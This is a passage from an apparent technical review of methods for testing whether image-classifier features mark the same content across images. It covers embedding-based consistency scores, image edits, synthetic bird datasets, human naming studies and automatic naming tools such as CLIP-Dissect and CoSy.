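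The last column offers a remedy because it uses the length of the average vector, which reveals a mixture but which cosine similarity ignores. If every pixel's vector has length 1, the squared length of their weighted average equals the average cosine similarity between pairs of pixels under the heatmap. It is 1 when all the marked pixels resemble each other and falls as the heatmap covers different things. Reporting it beside the score takes little extra computation, because the vectors already exist. Like the within-image term of locality, it describes spread, so a low value may only mean that the feature covers a whole animal.

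In the last two rows, heat in the wrong place inflates the score. Blurred heatmaps raise the switching feature's score from 0.50 to 0.80. In the bottom row the object never repeats, but the feature still scores 0.69 because the heatmaps also cover the sky behind the object. A tester who finds a moderately high score should check whether it stays high when the heatmaps keep only their hottest pixels.

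### Features that are rarely active

The formula also treats rare features badly, at least as printed. Suppose a feature is equally active in n images and marks exactly the same thing in all of them. Each image has the weight 1/n, so each pair has the weight 1/n². There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different images, and the sum can't exceed

n(n − 1)/n² = 1 − 1/n.

A perfect feature therefore scores 0.80 with five images, 0.90 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred, before the baseline is subtracted. If the activations are unequal, the maximum is 1 − Σ s(I)², which can be much lower. For example, it is 0.72 when one image has half the total activation and nine others share the rest equally.

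Class-specific features are affected most. ImageNet's test set has 50 images per class, and 5% of 50 is less than three, so the minimum of ten images would normally apply. A perfect class-specific feature would then score 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, while a perfect feature from a shared list, tested on a hundred images, would score 0.99. This makes the reported advantage over CRAFT even harder to judge.

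Dividing the consistency by 1 − Σ s(I)² removes the penalty for rare features, though users of the score should check whether their code already does this. The baseline lowers the maximum score, which needs a different correction. If C is the consistency after that division and R is the same quantity for random heatmaps, then (C − R)/(1 − R) is 0 for a feature no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the images. A class-specific feature with C = 0.70 and R = 0.40 would get 0.50, as would a shared feature with C = 0.50 and R = 0.

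### Distances between trained embeddings

Comparing features through vectors predates the C²-score. In *MACE*, Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) attached an explanation network to the last convolutional layer of a trained classifier. For each class, the network learns ten features, which they call concepts. Each is a weighted combination of the layer's channels and produces a map over the image. Another small network turns the map into an embedding of 32 numbers, meant to stay the same wherever the concept appears in the image.

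One paper tested cross-instance consistency, which it calls stability, on five concepts in ten images of foxes. It calculated the distance between every pair of the 50 embeddings, one for each concept in each image. Embeddings of one concept in different images lay closer together than embeddings of different concepts.

This is weak evidence, because the network was trained to produce exactly that result. For an anchor embedding a, another embedding p of the same concept from a different image, and an embedding n of a different concept, training minimises

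max(‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 1, 0).

The penalty disappears only when the squared distance to the other concept's embedding exceeds the squared distance to the same concept's embedding by at least 1. Small distances within a concept therefore show that the training worked. In principle, the embedding network could learn to give each concept a fixed vector regardless of what its heatmap marked, and the distances would look perfect even if the heatmap marked an ear in one image and a leg in another. DINOv2 was not used to train FaCT's features and was not optimized to make them look alike, so a consistency measurement based on it is stronger evidence.

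### Monosemanticity scores for whole images

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, also use an independent network, but without heatmaps. They examine CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common embedding space, and ask whether the images that activate a unit are similar as whole images. A unit is either one of CLIP's own neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

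For each unit they rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A second network, usually DINOv2, turns every image into one vector. The monosemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different images m and n, with each pair weighted by the product aₘaₙ of the two activations:

score = Σ aₘaₙ cos(m, n) / Σ aₘaₙ.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. It can't have produced the reported scores, which go up to 1.00. Under that formula, a feature active in 10 of 50,000 images would score practically zero, because at most 90 of the 2.5 billion pairs would have nonzero weight.

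With DINOv2 as the second network, CLIP's own neurons average 0.0135, and none scores above 0.01 after rounding. The best autoencoder features reach 0.57 to 0.86 when the autoencoder has as many features as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 when it has 64 times as many. Their averages are much lower, between 0.03 and 0.23 depending on the layer and the autoencoder. The perfect scores may be partly due to chance, because very wide autoencoders have tens of thousands of features, and one that is active in only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The lowest scores also become more extreme as the autoencoders grow, as one would expect if some features are active in only a few images.

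Autoencoder features score higher than CLIP's neurons partly because they are active in fewer images. If a neuron's rescaled activation is 0.5 in 99% of images and 1 in the remaining 1%, all of which show a parrot, then pairs of parrot images receive only (0.01/0.505)², or 0.04%, of the total weight. The neuron's score therefore barely differs from the average similarity of any two images. (This calculation is also new to this report.) An autoencoder feature is zero in most images, so its score depends only on the few that activate it. A comparison restricted to each unit's top images, as in the C²-score, would be fairer to the neurons.

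Sparser autoencoders score higher on this measure but reproduce less of the variation in CLIP's activations. When only one feature could be active per image on average, the mean score was 0.37 and the autoencoder reproduced 31% of the variation. With 50 features per image, the mean score fell to 0.07 and the autoencoder reproduced 75%. An explanation built from the sparser autoencoder's features would be tidier but would leave out more than half of the variation in CLIP's activations.

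Pach and colleagues tested the score with 1,000 questions answered by 71 people. Each question displayed the top 16 images of two units side by side and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority counted. They agreed with the score in 79% of cases overall. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were almost equal, close to guessing, and rose steadily with the difference. (For the largest differences, the paper gives 93.5% in the text and 100% in the appendix.)

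The score and the people both judged whole photographs, so their agreement does not rule out errors that come from ignoring where a feature is active. FaCT's wheel feature, for example, is active on several kinds of vehicle. The whole photographs may have little in common, in which case the feature would score badly even though it marks a wheel every time. The opposite error, a high score for an inconsistent feature, matters more when testing consistency across images of one class. All photographs of downy woodpeckers resemble each other, so the x-feature that moves from the red spot to another part of the bird would get a high monosemanticity score. Only a measure that uses the heatmap can detect this error.

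Features for broader concepts also score lower. In another experiment, Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, with features in five groups from general to specific. The three features in the most general group averaged 0.06, and those in the most specific group averaged 0.24. A feature for "plant" could identify plants correctly every time and still score low, because plants look so different from one another.

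### The second network decides what counts as similar

Except for the distances in MACE, these measures are all open to the objection that they rate a feature as consistent only if another network represents its images or regions similarly. The classifier may have a regular feature for which DINOv2 has no counterpart. The channel for thin white strokes, which responds to watermarks, whiskers and spiders' webs, is a likely example. DINOv2 might also give similar vectors to a red head and a brown one because both are birds' heads, and the measure would then miss a difference that the classifier relies on.

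The scores depend on which second network is used. Pach and colleagues rated the same units of CLIP's last layer once with DINOv2 and once with a smaller CLIP model. The autoencoder in this table has four times as many features as the layer has neurons.

| Units | Average, judged by DINOv2 | Average, judged by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.23 | 0.62 |

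A score of 0.48 would be excellent with DINOv2 but is no better than an ordinary neuron's score with CLIP. The tool used to refine DINOv2's grid also affects the score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that LoftUp made unrelated pixels generally similar, so that a point on a broom resembled points in photographs with no broom. They removed this similarity by subtracting the dataset's average vector from every pixel's vector. This step matters less with AnyUp, a newer tool.

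Several results weaken the objection. The ranking is more robust than the exact scores. Autoencoder features scored higher than plain neurons with either judge, and also when the smaller CLIP model judged SigLIP, another model for images and text. The two judges also predicted people's choices about equally well. For example, for pairs of units whose DINOv2 scores differed by 0.3 to 0.4, the majority agreed with DINOv2 in 81% of cases and with CLIP in 82%. People's ratings of FaCT's features also weaken the objection.

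Part labels also depend on judgement, because somebody decided that a bird has 15 parts and that six of them are on its head. Those decisions affected locality and the consistency score of Huang and colleagues. But people can read and dispute a list of 15 parts, whereas DINOv2's criteria for similarity aren't written down. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open what DINOv2's limits are for different kinds of features and whether there is a better way to judge similarity.

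Two networks that agree may both be wrong in the same way, particularly if they were trained on similar photographs or with similar methods. It is therefore sensible to choose a second network trained differently from the classifier under test, and then to repeat the measurement with a different second network. If the ranking of features changes with the choice of second network, it isn't very reliable.

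Where part annotations exist, a tester can use them to check the second network. This check is a new suggestion. The tester takes the labelled bird photographs and draws artificial heatmaps for features whose consistency is known in advance. One feature always marks the beak, and another marks the beak in half the images and the tail in the rest. If the second network gives both about the same score, it can't detect movement between those parts, and a high score for a real feature on similar photographs is weak evidence that the feature is consistent. If the scores are far apart, the tester can use them as reference points for judging the real features. The tester can then repeat the check with the forehead and the crown, which are close together and look alike on many birds, to find out how small a movement the second network can detect.

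## Testing whether the same region carries the same content

If a feature always marks the head, part labels can't show whether it responds to the head's colour or shape, and a second network may not distinguish the two either. The direct test is to change only the head's colour in the photograph and measure the feature's activation again.

*This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced the ProtoPNet network, relies on looking at examples. It states that the image patches closest to a prototype generally all show the same concept, and illustrates this with three prototypes, whose closest patches show albatross heads, yellow stripes on warblers' wings and gulls' feet. But patches that look alike to people may match the prototype for different reasons, and later researchers edited images to find out whether they do.

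### Changing one visual characteristic at a time

Nauta and colleagues made their five edits with ordinary image-processing tools. They lowered contrast by blending each photograph with its average grey, and lowered saturation by blending it with a greyscale copy. They shifted the hue, bent shapes by moving pixels along a sine wave, and smoothed texture with a noise-removal filter that mostly preserves outlines.

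For edit i, prototype j and image k, the local score is the drop in similarity,

φᵢⱼₖ = gⱼₖ − ĝᵢⱼₖ,

where g is the similarity before the edit and ĝ the similarity after it. Both come from the same cell of the grid. Otherwise the highest similarity could move to another part of the bird after the edit, and the difference would compare two places. The global score of a characteristic is the average of these drops over the training images, weighted by g so that images without the prototype count for little:

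Φᵢⱼ = Σₖ gⱼₖ φᵢⱼₖ / Σₖ gⱼₖ.

Hue, shape and texture mattered a great deal to some prototypes and hardly at all to others. Saturation and contrast had moderate effects throughout.

Prototypes that look alike to people can depend on different characteristics. Four White Pelican prototypes show much the same thing, but on one test photograph, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture. In a larger comparison, 93 of the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same species were very close in the network's embedding space without being identical. Most of these 93 pairs had similar global scores, so one prototype in each may be redundant, but a few pairs had clearly different scores.

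This comparison is partly circular because Nauta and colleagues chose the 93 pairs by their distance in the embedding space, and two prototypes that are close there will react similarly to almost any edit. They did not ask people which prototypes looked alike, so the pelican example is a better guide to what a viewer might misread, although it is a single case.

Drops in similarity are hard to compare between images. ProtoPNet converts the squared distance d between a patch and a prototype into the similarity ln((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is tiny. If an edit raises d from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity drops by 0.61, but if it raises d from 1.0 to 1.1, the similarity drops by only 0.05. The same increase in distance therefore produces a larger drop in images that match the prototype closely. It is safer to rank the edits within each image and compare the rankings, or to work with the distances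 themselves.

### Four images and three edits

The global score is an average over images, so it can't show whether a feature's content is the same in every image. The table gives invented figures for two features that always mark the head. Each number is the percentage by which the feature's activation drops when the tester edits only the head.

| Image | Feature C: hue | Feature C: shape | Feature C: texture | Feature D: hue | Feature D: shape | Feature D: texture |
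|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 28 | 4 | 58 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 31 | 6 | 55 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 31 | 29 | 5 | 4 | 56 | 4 |
| 4 | 29 | 32 | 5 | 3 | 57 | 5 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 5 |

Feature C reacts to the edits the same way in all four images. It seems to respond to a combination of colour and shape, such as a red crest, and loses some activation when either changes. Feature D responds to colour in the first two images and to shape in the others. The two features have identical averages and heatmaps, but their rows differ. For hue, the standard deviation across the images is 1.6 for C and 26.5 for D. A tester should report this spread alongside the average.

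Nauta and colleagues checked their global scores by calculating them once from the training images and once from the test images, and concluded that the scores generalise. Feature D would pass such a check if both sets contained the same mixture of images. (The statistics are also odd. The researchers cite extremely small p-values as confirmation that the two sets of scores don't differ, but a small p-value in that test normally indicates a difference.)

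Rows can also differ for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. White, grey and black pixels have no hue to shift, so a hue edit does nothing to a white head, and a zero in that row is uninformative. The tester should therefore record how much each edit changed the pixels in the region.

Features that respond to either of two cues are harder to detect. Suppose a feature's activation is the larger of its responses to "red" and to "pointed", and a bird's head triggers both equally strongly. Removing one cue leaves the other, so the activation falls only when both are removed. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores treat the characteristics as separate, so a tester who finds that every score is zero should try the edits in pairs.

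### Removing and replacing parts of synthetic birds

Editing one part of a real photograph cleanly is difficult. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem by rendering every image from a three-dimensional model, so a computer can draw the same bird again from the same angle without its beak. Its designers made four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six kinds of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of them at random as species. Backgrounds, lighting and viewpoint vary from image to image. Turbé and colleagues later measured consistency on this dataset.

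Hesse and colleagues removed the parts of each test bird one at a time and recorded how far the score for its species fell. They then checked whether explanations ranked the parts in the same order. On their scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means unrelated ones. The best of 24 combinations of network and explanation method reached 0.79. ProtoPNet got 0.24, so its explanations tended to reverse the true order. ProtoPNet's boxes may explain much of this low result, because its ranking score was much higher when other researchers replaced them with similarity maps.

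A separate check compared 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched in test images with the patches that defined the prototypes. Only 510 touched the same kind of part as the prototype. That figure overstates the agreement, because 18.5% of the test patches contained four or five of the five parts and were almost certain to match. Another 26.3% touched no part, though some of these may have been on the bird's body, which doesn't count as a part.

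To test cross-instance consistency, the tester would repeat the masking check used on heatmaps but record the feature's activation instead of the species score. If masking the beak lowers the activation on every bird, the feature depends on beaks, but it could still depend on the colour of one beak and the curve of another.

Replacing the beak would settle that. This use of the dataset is a new suggestion. The tester renders one bird with each of the four beaks, records the feature's activation for each, and repeats this for many birds. A feature with constant content should rank the beaks in the same order on every bird. If the order changes with the wings or the species, the feature doesn't respond to the beak alone. Some variants of a part differ in shape and others in colour, so the ranking also hints at which matters.

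Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations correspond to a species, so nearly all of these altered birds would belong to none. Their species scores would have no correct answer, which would make those scores awkward to test, but a feature's activation can be tested without one.

Hesse and colleagues note that their images don't reflect every difficulty of real photographs, and they recommend testing on natural images as well. A feature learned from cartoon birds also differs from one learned from photographs. The dataset can therefore show whether a type of explanation method tends to produce consistent features, but not whether a particular feature in an existing bird classifier is consistent.

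### Deleting a concept and recolouring a bird

One can also leave the photograph unchanged and intervene inside the model. *Bi-ICE* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attaches a module to an image classifier, and the module represents each patch of an image as a mixture of learned concept vectors. The score for a class is then a sum with one term per concept. Each term depends on how strongly the concept is present across the patches and how much it counts towards that class. One deletes a concept by removing its term.

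The researchers trained the module on 50 bird species with 20 concepts and no human concept labels. Deleting concepts in order of estimated importance lowered accuracy faster than deleting them at random, and adding them in that order raised it faster. Training that favoured fewer active concepts per patch strengthened both effects.

These results support the importance scores, but they show only how much a concept affects the model's predictions, not what the concept means. Deleting a concept that means "red head" on some birds and "pointed beak" on others would lower accuracy as much as deleting two concepts that each had one of those meanings and together played the same role. Deletion and insertion checks on heatmaps differ in that they remove pixels, but they also don't show what a concept responds to within a region.

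The Bi-ICE paper also tests a real photograph of a Painted Bunting, edited to make the bird's body black. After the edit, the concept for a grey primary colour became active, and the model classified the bird as a Gray Catbird. The explanation and the prediction changed together in a sensible direction, although grey isn't quite black. But this is only one photograph, and recolouring a whole body shows little about what a feature detects in one region.

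The same technique would work well on the downy woodpecker from the opening example. If a feature means "red spot", painting the male's red spot black should sharply lower its activation. Painting a red spot on a female's head should raise the activation and move the heatmap to the spot. If the first edit works on every male but the second has no effect on females, the feature depends on more than the spot, perhaps on some other detail of the male's head.

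### Changes that people cannot see

The edits so far change properties that people can name, but a feature may also depend on differences that no one would notice. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network represents two patches similarly exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested each direction of this condition separately.

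To show that patches can be similar for the network and not for people, they searched for faint noise that would move a prototype's match from, say, a bird's head to its stomach. The search maximised

(average similarity at the new place) − (average similarity at the old place),

while changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They altered only the patches involved. In the published examples, the prototype of a head matched the stomach even more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still named the right species.

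The researchers then tried this on the five most active prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if they could move at least one of the five. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs on one version of ProtoPNet and 93.0% on another. This rule makes individual prototypes look more fragile than they are. If all five were equally easy to move and independent of one another, a rate of 99.5% would require a success rate of only 65% per prototype, though that is still very high for noise that people can't see.

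Training the network on images with similar noise reduced the rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. The noise was designed to cause this failure, and ordinary photographs don't contain it.

The other experiment is more worrying in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. To people, the compressed copies look almost the same as the originals. The researchers then tested the network on photographs with and without this compression.

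| Backbone | Accuracy, same species compressed | Accuracy, nothing compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from the species whose photographs had been compressed in training. If the two halves contain about the same number of photographs, accuracy on those species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to recognise them using traces of the compression. Similarities to the most active prototypes also dropped sharply on the original photographs, and different prototypes often became the most active.

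A prototype in such a network could mark the head in every photograph and pass every test of location while partly matching the effects of compression. Its content might even be perfectly consistent across the compressed files. It would fail only on photographs from another source, and its heatmaps would not show why. A tester whose photographs come from several cameras or websites should therefore add recompression to the list of edits.

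### Images unlike the training data

The most serious objection to all these tests is that an edited image may be unlike the images the network was trained on. A feature's activation may then drop because the image is unfamiliar, not because the edit removed what the feature responds to. Turbé and colleagues raise this objection to tests that remove pixels, and it applies equally to tests that bend outlines or shift colours. Unfamiliarity could also produce the pattern seen in feature D, because the same shift in hue might turn one bird's red head orange, which is common in nature, and another's yellow head green, which is much rarer.

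Nauta and colleagues tried to keep their edits modest and equally strong by adjusting each one until the average distance inside the network between the original and edited training images was 0.0002. This is sensible, but a few images may have changed much more than the average, so it would be better to record the distance for each image. The distance also depends on the network under test. If that network barely responds to hue, the hue shift must be stronger to reach 0.0002. The scores therefore compare a prototype's sensitivity with that of the whole network, not with how large the change looks to a person.

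Training on edited images removes most of the objection. Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts at random from each bird in half of their training set, so birds without beaks were already familiar to the network at test time. When an incomplete bird fit several species, the training treated all of them as equally correct. Birds with replaced beaks, as suggested above, would be a little less familiar, because the network would have seen every part in training but not every combination.

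This solution isn't available for a classifier that someone else has already trained. Retraining can also remove the fault that the test should find, so testing the new network doesn't show whether the original has that fault. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, accuracy on compressed and uncompressed test sets differed by less than two percentage points, and the similarities became much less erratic.

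For an existing classifier, the tester can use several controls that take less work. The tester can make the same edit to another part of the bird. If shifting the hue of the tail lowers a head feature as much as shifting the hue of the head, the edit is disturbing the network in general. The tester can also check other features that are active on the head. If they all drop by the same proportion, the result is weak evidence about the feature under test. The tester should process the original and edited photographs with the same software and save them in the same file format, because the compression experiment shows that saving a file can affect the result as much as editing it.

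Edits that add something to an image are more convincing than edits that remove something, because many kinds of damage can lower an activation. If a tester paints a red spot and one feature's activation rises there while other features stay unchanged, the unfamiliarity of the edited image is unlikely to be the cause.

The remaining control uses unedited photographs. Nauta and colleagues examined a prototype that shows red webbed feet, and their edits suggested that it depended on hue and hardly on shape. They then looked for its closest matches among test photographs of other species and found birds whose feet were red but not webbed. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but the edits suggested that hue was only modestly important, and its closest matches included black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. In both cases, the photographs confirmed what the edits had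 suggested. The check works only if the dataset contains birds that have one trait without the other.

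## Naming the feature, and why unnamed features are hard to check

Nauta and colleagues could look for birds with red but unwebbed feet because they already had a description of the prototype. An x-feature has no description, only an activation and a heatmap for each image, so anyone testing its consistency must first decide what two heatmaps need to have in common.

The tests covered so far all use descriptions that were not made for the feature being tested. They label a heatmap "beak" or "left wing" using part annotations, represent it as a vector using DINOv2, or characterize it by hue, shape or texture using image edits. A feature may therefore score low because it mixes several things, or because it responds to one thing that the description divides, as room labels divide a bed into pillows, blankets and sheets.

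A high score can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose an x-feature's heatmap falls on the head in every test photograph of a goldfinch. The x-feature passes, but it could be detecting foreheads, the colour red or a round outline against the sky, so the tester doesn't know what to expect when a goldfinch has a dull forehead or turns away from the camera. Naming the x-feature would let the tester make a prediction and test it on the next photograph.

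It matters when the name is chosen, because people who have just looked at a set of heatmaps choose a name that fits them. Take a feature whose heatmap falls at random on one of five parts. If someone looks at five images and names the feature after its most frequent part, the name fits 46% of those images on average, but only 20% of new ones. (This calculation is new, as are the recalculations of published figures below.)

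People have more freedom when they name a feature in their own words than when they choose from a list of five parts. "Thin white strokes" covers watermarks, whiskers and spiders' webs, but hardly anyone would have thought of it before seeing all three. If no broader term exists, people can join two descriptions, such as "red spot or striped back", to fit a mixed feature perfectly.

### Why the Oregon team left its features unnamed

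The Oregon State team explained classifiers without human language, and *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives two reasons. People and networks may not reason in the same way, so human terms could misrepresent what a network does. People may also lack a concept for what the network uses, even when its decision is correct. The team hoped people could learn from such networks, as they already have in Go and chess.

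The concern is realistic, because the networks that learned to recognise birds by traces of JPEG compression used a feature that no one looking at the photographs would have named.

But the team still needed people's concepts to judge the result. The retrospective argues that training should push each x-feature to explain only "one thing", as people understand it, but concedes that this is extremely hard to measure automatically. Distances between images, or between a network's activations, may not match people's judgement of what counts as the same. So the team asked people, in the interactive naming study.

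### Five people group the same heatmaps

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues gave five annotators the 1,502 heatmaps that the 90% rule had kept for the twelve bird species. The interface did not sort a species' heatmaps by x-feature. Annotators could create, merge and name groups, and move heatmaps between them. They could also leave a heatmap out or discard it as noise. The instructions asked them not to create groups of only one or two images, and the researchers later removed the few groups that were that small.

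Leaving the heatmaps unsorted is the best part of the design. An annotator who knew that twenty heatmaps came from one x-feature would look for something they had in common, and people easily find meaningless patterns, as the annotators of BERT's random directions did. In this study, the groups depended only on how the heatmaps looked, and the researchers could check afterwards whether the groups matched the x-features.

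For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones. Most often all five named a heatmap, and the next most common outcome was that none did. Some unnamed heatmaps marked the edge of the photograph or a patch of background with no clear meaning. Others made sense to an annotator but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group, which a larger test set might solve.

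Most photographs had at least one named heatmap, but most annotators named every heatmap in fewer than half the photographs. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues think this is because one x-feature usually dominates the decision, and the others are too weak to produce recognisable heatmaps. That would make many unnamed heatmaps unimportant. Some could still show a concept that people lack. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out, because the same unfamiliar pattern would puzzle all five.

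### Purity in both directions

The researchers compared the annotators' named groups, which the study calls concepts, with the x-features by calculating purity in two directions. Feature-to-concept purity is the share of an x-feature's named heatmaps that have its most common name. If an x-feature has 9 heatmaps named "eye", 7 named "wing" and 4 named "tail", its purity is 9/20, or 0.45. For a whole species, the researchers added up the counts of each x-feature's most common name and divided by the total number of named heatmaps. Concept-to-feature purity is the share of a concept's heatmaps that come from its most common x-feature.

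The table gives averages over the five annotators. The last column, explained further on, measures how well pairs of annotators agreed on the groups.

| Species | Heatmaps | Feature-to-concept purity | Concept-to-feature purity | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged Blackbird | 120 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Black-capped Vireo | 81 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Northern Fulmar | 73 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
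| Green Jay | 167 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Crested Auklet | 108 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Brewer Blackbird | 158 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Elegant Tern | 124 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Mallard | 138 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Black Tern | 125 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Green-tailed Towhee | 120 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Laysan Albatross | 118 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Common Tern | 170 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

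Averaged over the twelve species, feature-to-concept purity is 0.57 and concept-to-feature purity is 0.71. (The averages printed in the paper are lower, and match the figures for the individual species only if one divides the sum for twelve species by 13.) An x-feature is therefore more likely to cover several concepts than a concept is to be spread over several x-features. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues expected this, since a photograph often has only two or three important x-features and annotators usually made more groups than that.

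Taken at face value, these results are poor for the x-features. For the Common Tern, the most common names cover little more than a third of the named heatmaps. The calculation also excludes unnamed heatmaps. If 20% to 40% of all heatmaps were unnamed and each counted as a miss, the average would fall from 0.57 to between 0.34 and 0.45.

However, purity depends on the annotator's names as well as the features. An annotator who called both the wing and the tail "feathers" would raise the purity in the example from 0.45 to 0.55, and one who called everything "bird" would raise it to 1. Merging names can never lower feature-to-concept purity. For the Brewer Blackbird, purity ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across five annotators who saw the same heatmaps. That range is almost as wide as the range of averages across all twelve species.

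High purity can also be uninformative. The Black-capped Vireo has the second-highest feature-to-concept purity, but according to one annotator's names, "eye" was the only reason for the prediction in 88% of the photographs. Purity can't be lower than the share of the most common name, so when nearly every heatmap is named "eye", even an x-feature chosen at random would look pure.

Concept-to-feature purity has a similar minimum, the share of the most common x-feature. The Northern Fulmar has 73 heatmaps from 60 photographs. If one x-feature supplied a heatmap for every photograph, it would account for 82% of the heatmaps, and groups formed at random would score about 0.82 or more. The actual score of 0.90 would then be at most about 0.08 above chance.

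Reporting both purities makes careless naming easier to detect. If every heatmap is named "bird", feature-to-concept purity is perfect, but concept-to-feature purity drops to its minimum. Giving each heatmap a different name makes concept-to-feature purity perfect and reduces feature-to-concept purity to its minimum. A tester should report both minimums beside the scores.

### Agreement on groups and on words

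To compare two annotators, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues paired one annotator's groups with the other's so that the paired groups shared as many heatmaps as possible. Agreement is the number of these shared heatmaps divided by the number that both annotators named. With each group paired to at most one other, agreement averaged 0.78 over all species and pairs of annotators. The lowest agreement between any two annotators was 0.52, for the Green-tailed Towhee.

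Agreement rose to 0.91 when one group could match several, which allows for annotators who divide the bird more or less finely. In one example, one annotator's "open wing" and "body" together matched another's "wing". But the one-to-one figure is the safer measure, because under the looser matching an annotator who put every heatmap into a single group would agree perfectly with everyone.

The annotators' names for the groups varied more than the groups themselves. Weighted by the number of shared heatmaps, 57% of matched groups had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". The figure rose to 98% when the researchers also accepted pairs in which one name included the other, but this counts "wing" and "wing and eye" as a match. A program that compared only the annotators' words would therefore either miss many real matches or accept some very loose ones.

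Agreement of 0.78 makes it unlikely that one annotator's odd choices caused the low purities. It doesn't show that the names were at the right level, because all five people may have divided the bird in the same unsuitable way. The published names are mostly body parts, so an x-feature that responded to golden plumage would be spread across the groups for wings, backs and breasts, whoever did the sorting.

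The table supports this caution. Across the twelve species, the correlation between feature-to-concept purity and one-to-one agreement is 0.91, so the features look worst where the annotators agree least on how to group the heatmaps. Mixed or blurry heatmaps could lower both figures, but so could heatmaps that people can reasonably group in several ways, in which case the x-features might be fine. A dominant name such as "eye" raises both figures, which probably explains part of the correlation.

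A follow-up study, *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), tested interactive naming on two recognition tasks. It reports that participants needed only a few concepts to explain the predictions and again agreed on them to a significant degree.

### Choosing names from a word list

Five people can sort 1,502 heatmaps, but a sparse autoencoder may have 16,000 features, so researchers have automated the naming. A widely used three-step method, described in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), relies on CLIP's shared embedding space for images and texts.

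1. CLIP turns each image in a probe dataset and each word on a list into a vector. The inner product of an image's vector and a word's vector measures how well the word fits the image.
2. The network under test processes the same images, and the method records the feature's average activation over the grid for each one.
3. The method compares the list of activations with each word's list of inner products and picks the word whose list is most similar.

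The method chooses the word that best fits the images in which the feature is active and doesn't fit the others. It doesn't use the heatmap to make this choice. If a feature responds to the hoop on a basketball court, "basketball" may fit the photographs better than "hoop" does, and the method would then name the feature after the scene instead of the hoop.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name six features of their FaCT classifier with common English words. They had selected the features to explain why the network mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. The resulting names were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". The researchers themselves interpreted the "rugby" feature as a person with a shirt and the "flexible" feature as limbs.

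It is easy to see where each word came from. Photographs with prominent bare limbs, for example, often show athletes or dancers, and "flexible" suits them. But "flexible" would be useless for a consistency test, because nobody could point to the part of a photograph that is flexible. Each of the six names was also picked as the best of the top three candidates for its feature, so hindsight influenced the choice. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues conclude that existing methods can name FaCT's features well, but six features are too few to establish this.

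### Testing a name on new images

A common way to evaluate a name is to show people the images that activate the feature most and ask whether the name fits. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that these images may not represent the feature's behaviour in general. They instead use an image generator to make pictures from the name, run them through the network, and compare the feature's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs.

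They use two scores, AUC and MAD. For AUC, they pair generated pictures with control photographs and compute the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the feature more. AUC is 1 for a perfect name and 0.5 for a random one. MAD is the difference between the average activations for the generated pictures and the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation for the control photographs.

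Kopf and colleagues first checked the scores on output neurons, whose correct names are known because each stands for one class. For 50 neurons in each of four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested three naming methods on the second-to-last layer of six networks, where no one knows the correct names.

| Naming method | How it finds a name | Average AUC across the six networks |
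|---|---|---|
| MILAN | A trained captioning model writes a description | 0.44–0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks the best match from a word list | 0.78–0.95 |
| INVERT | Picks the dataset label that the neuron distinguishes best | 0.73–0.96 |

MILAN's names were often little better than random ones. Its names tended to be phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably, so the test may underrate them somewhat. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses names by maximising AUC. Names generally scored worse in earlier layers, where features are harder to put into words.

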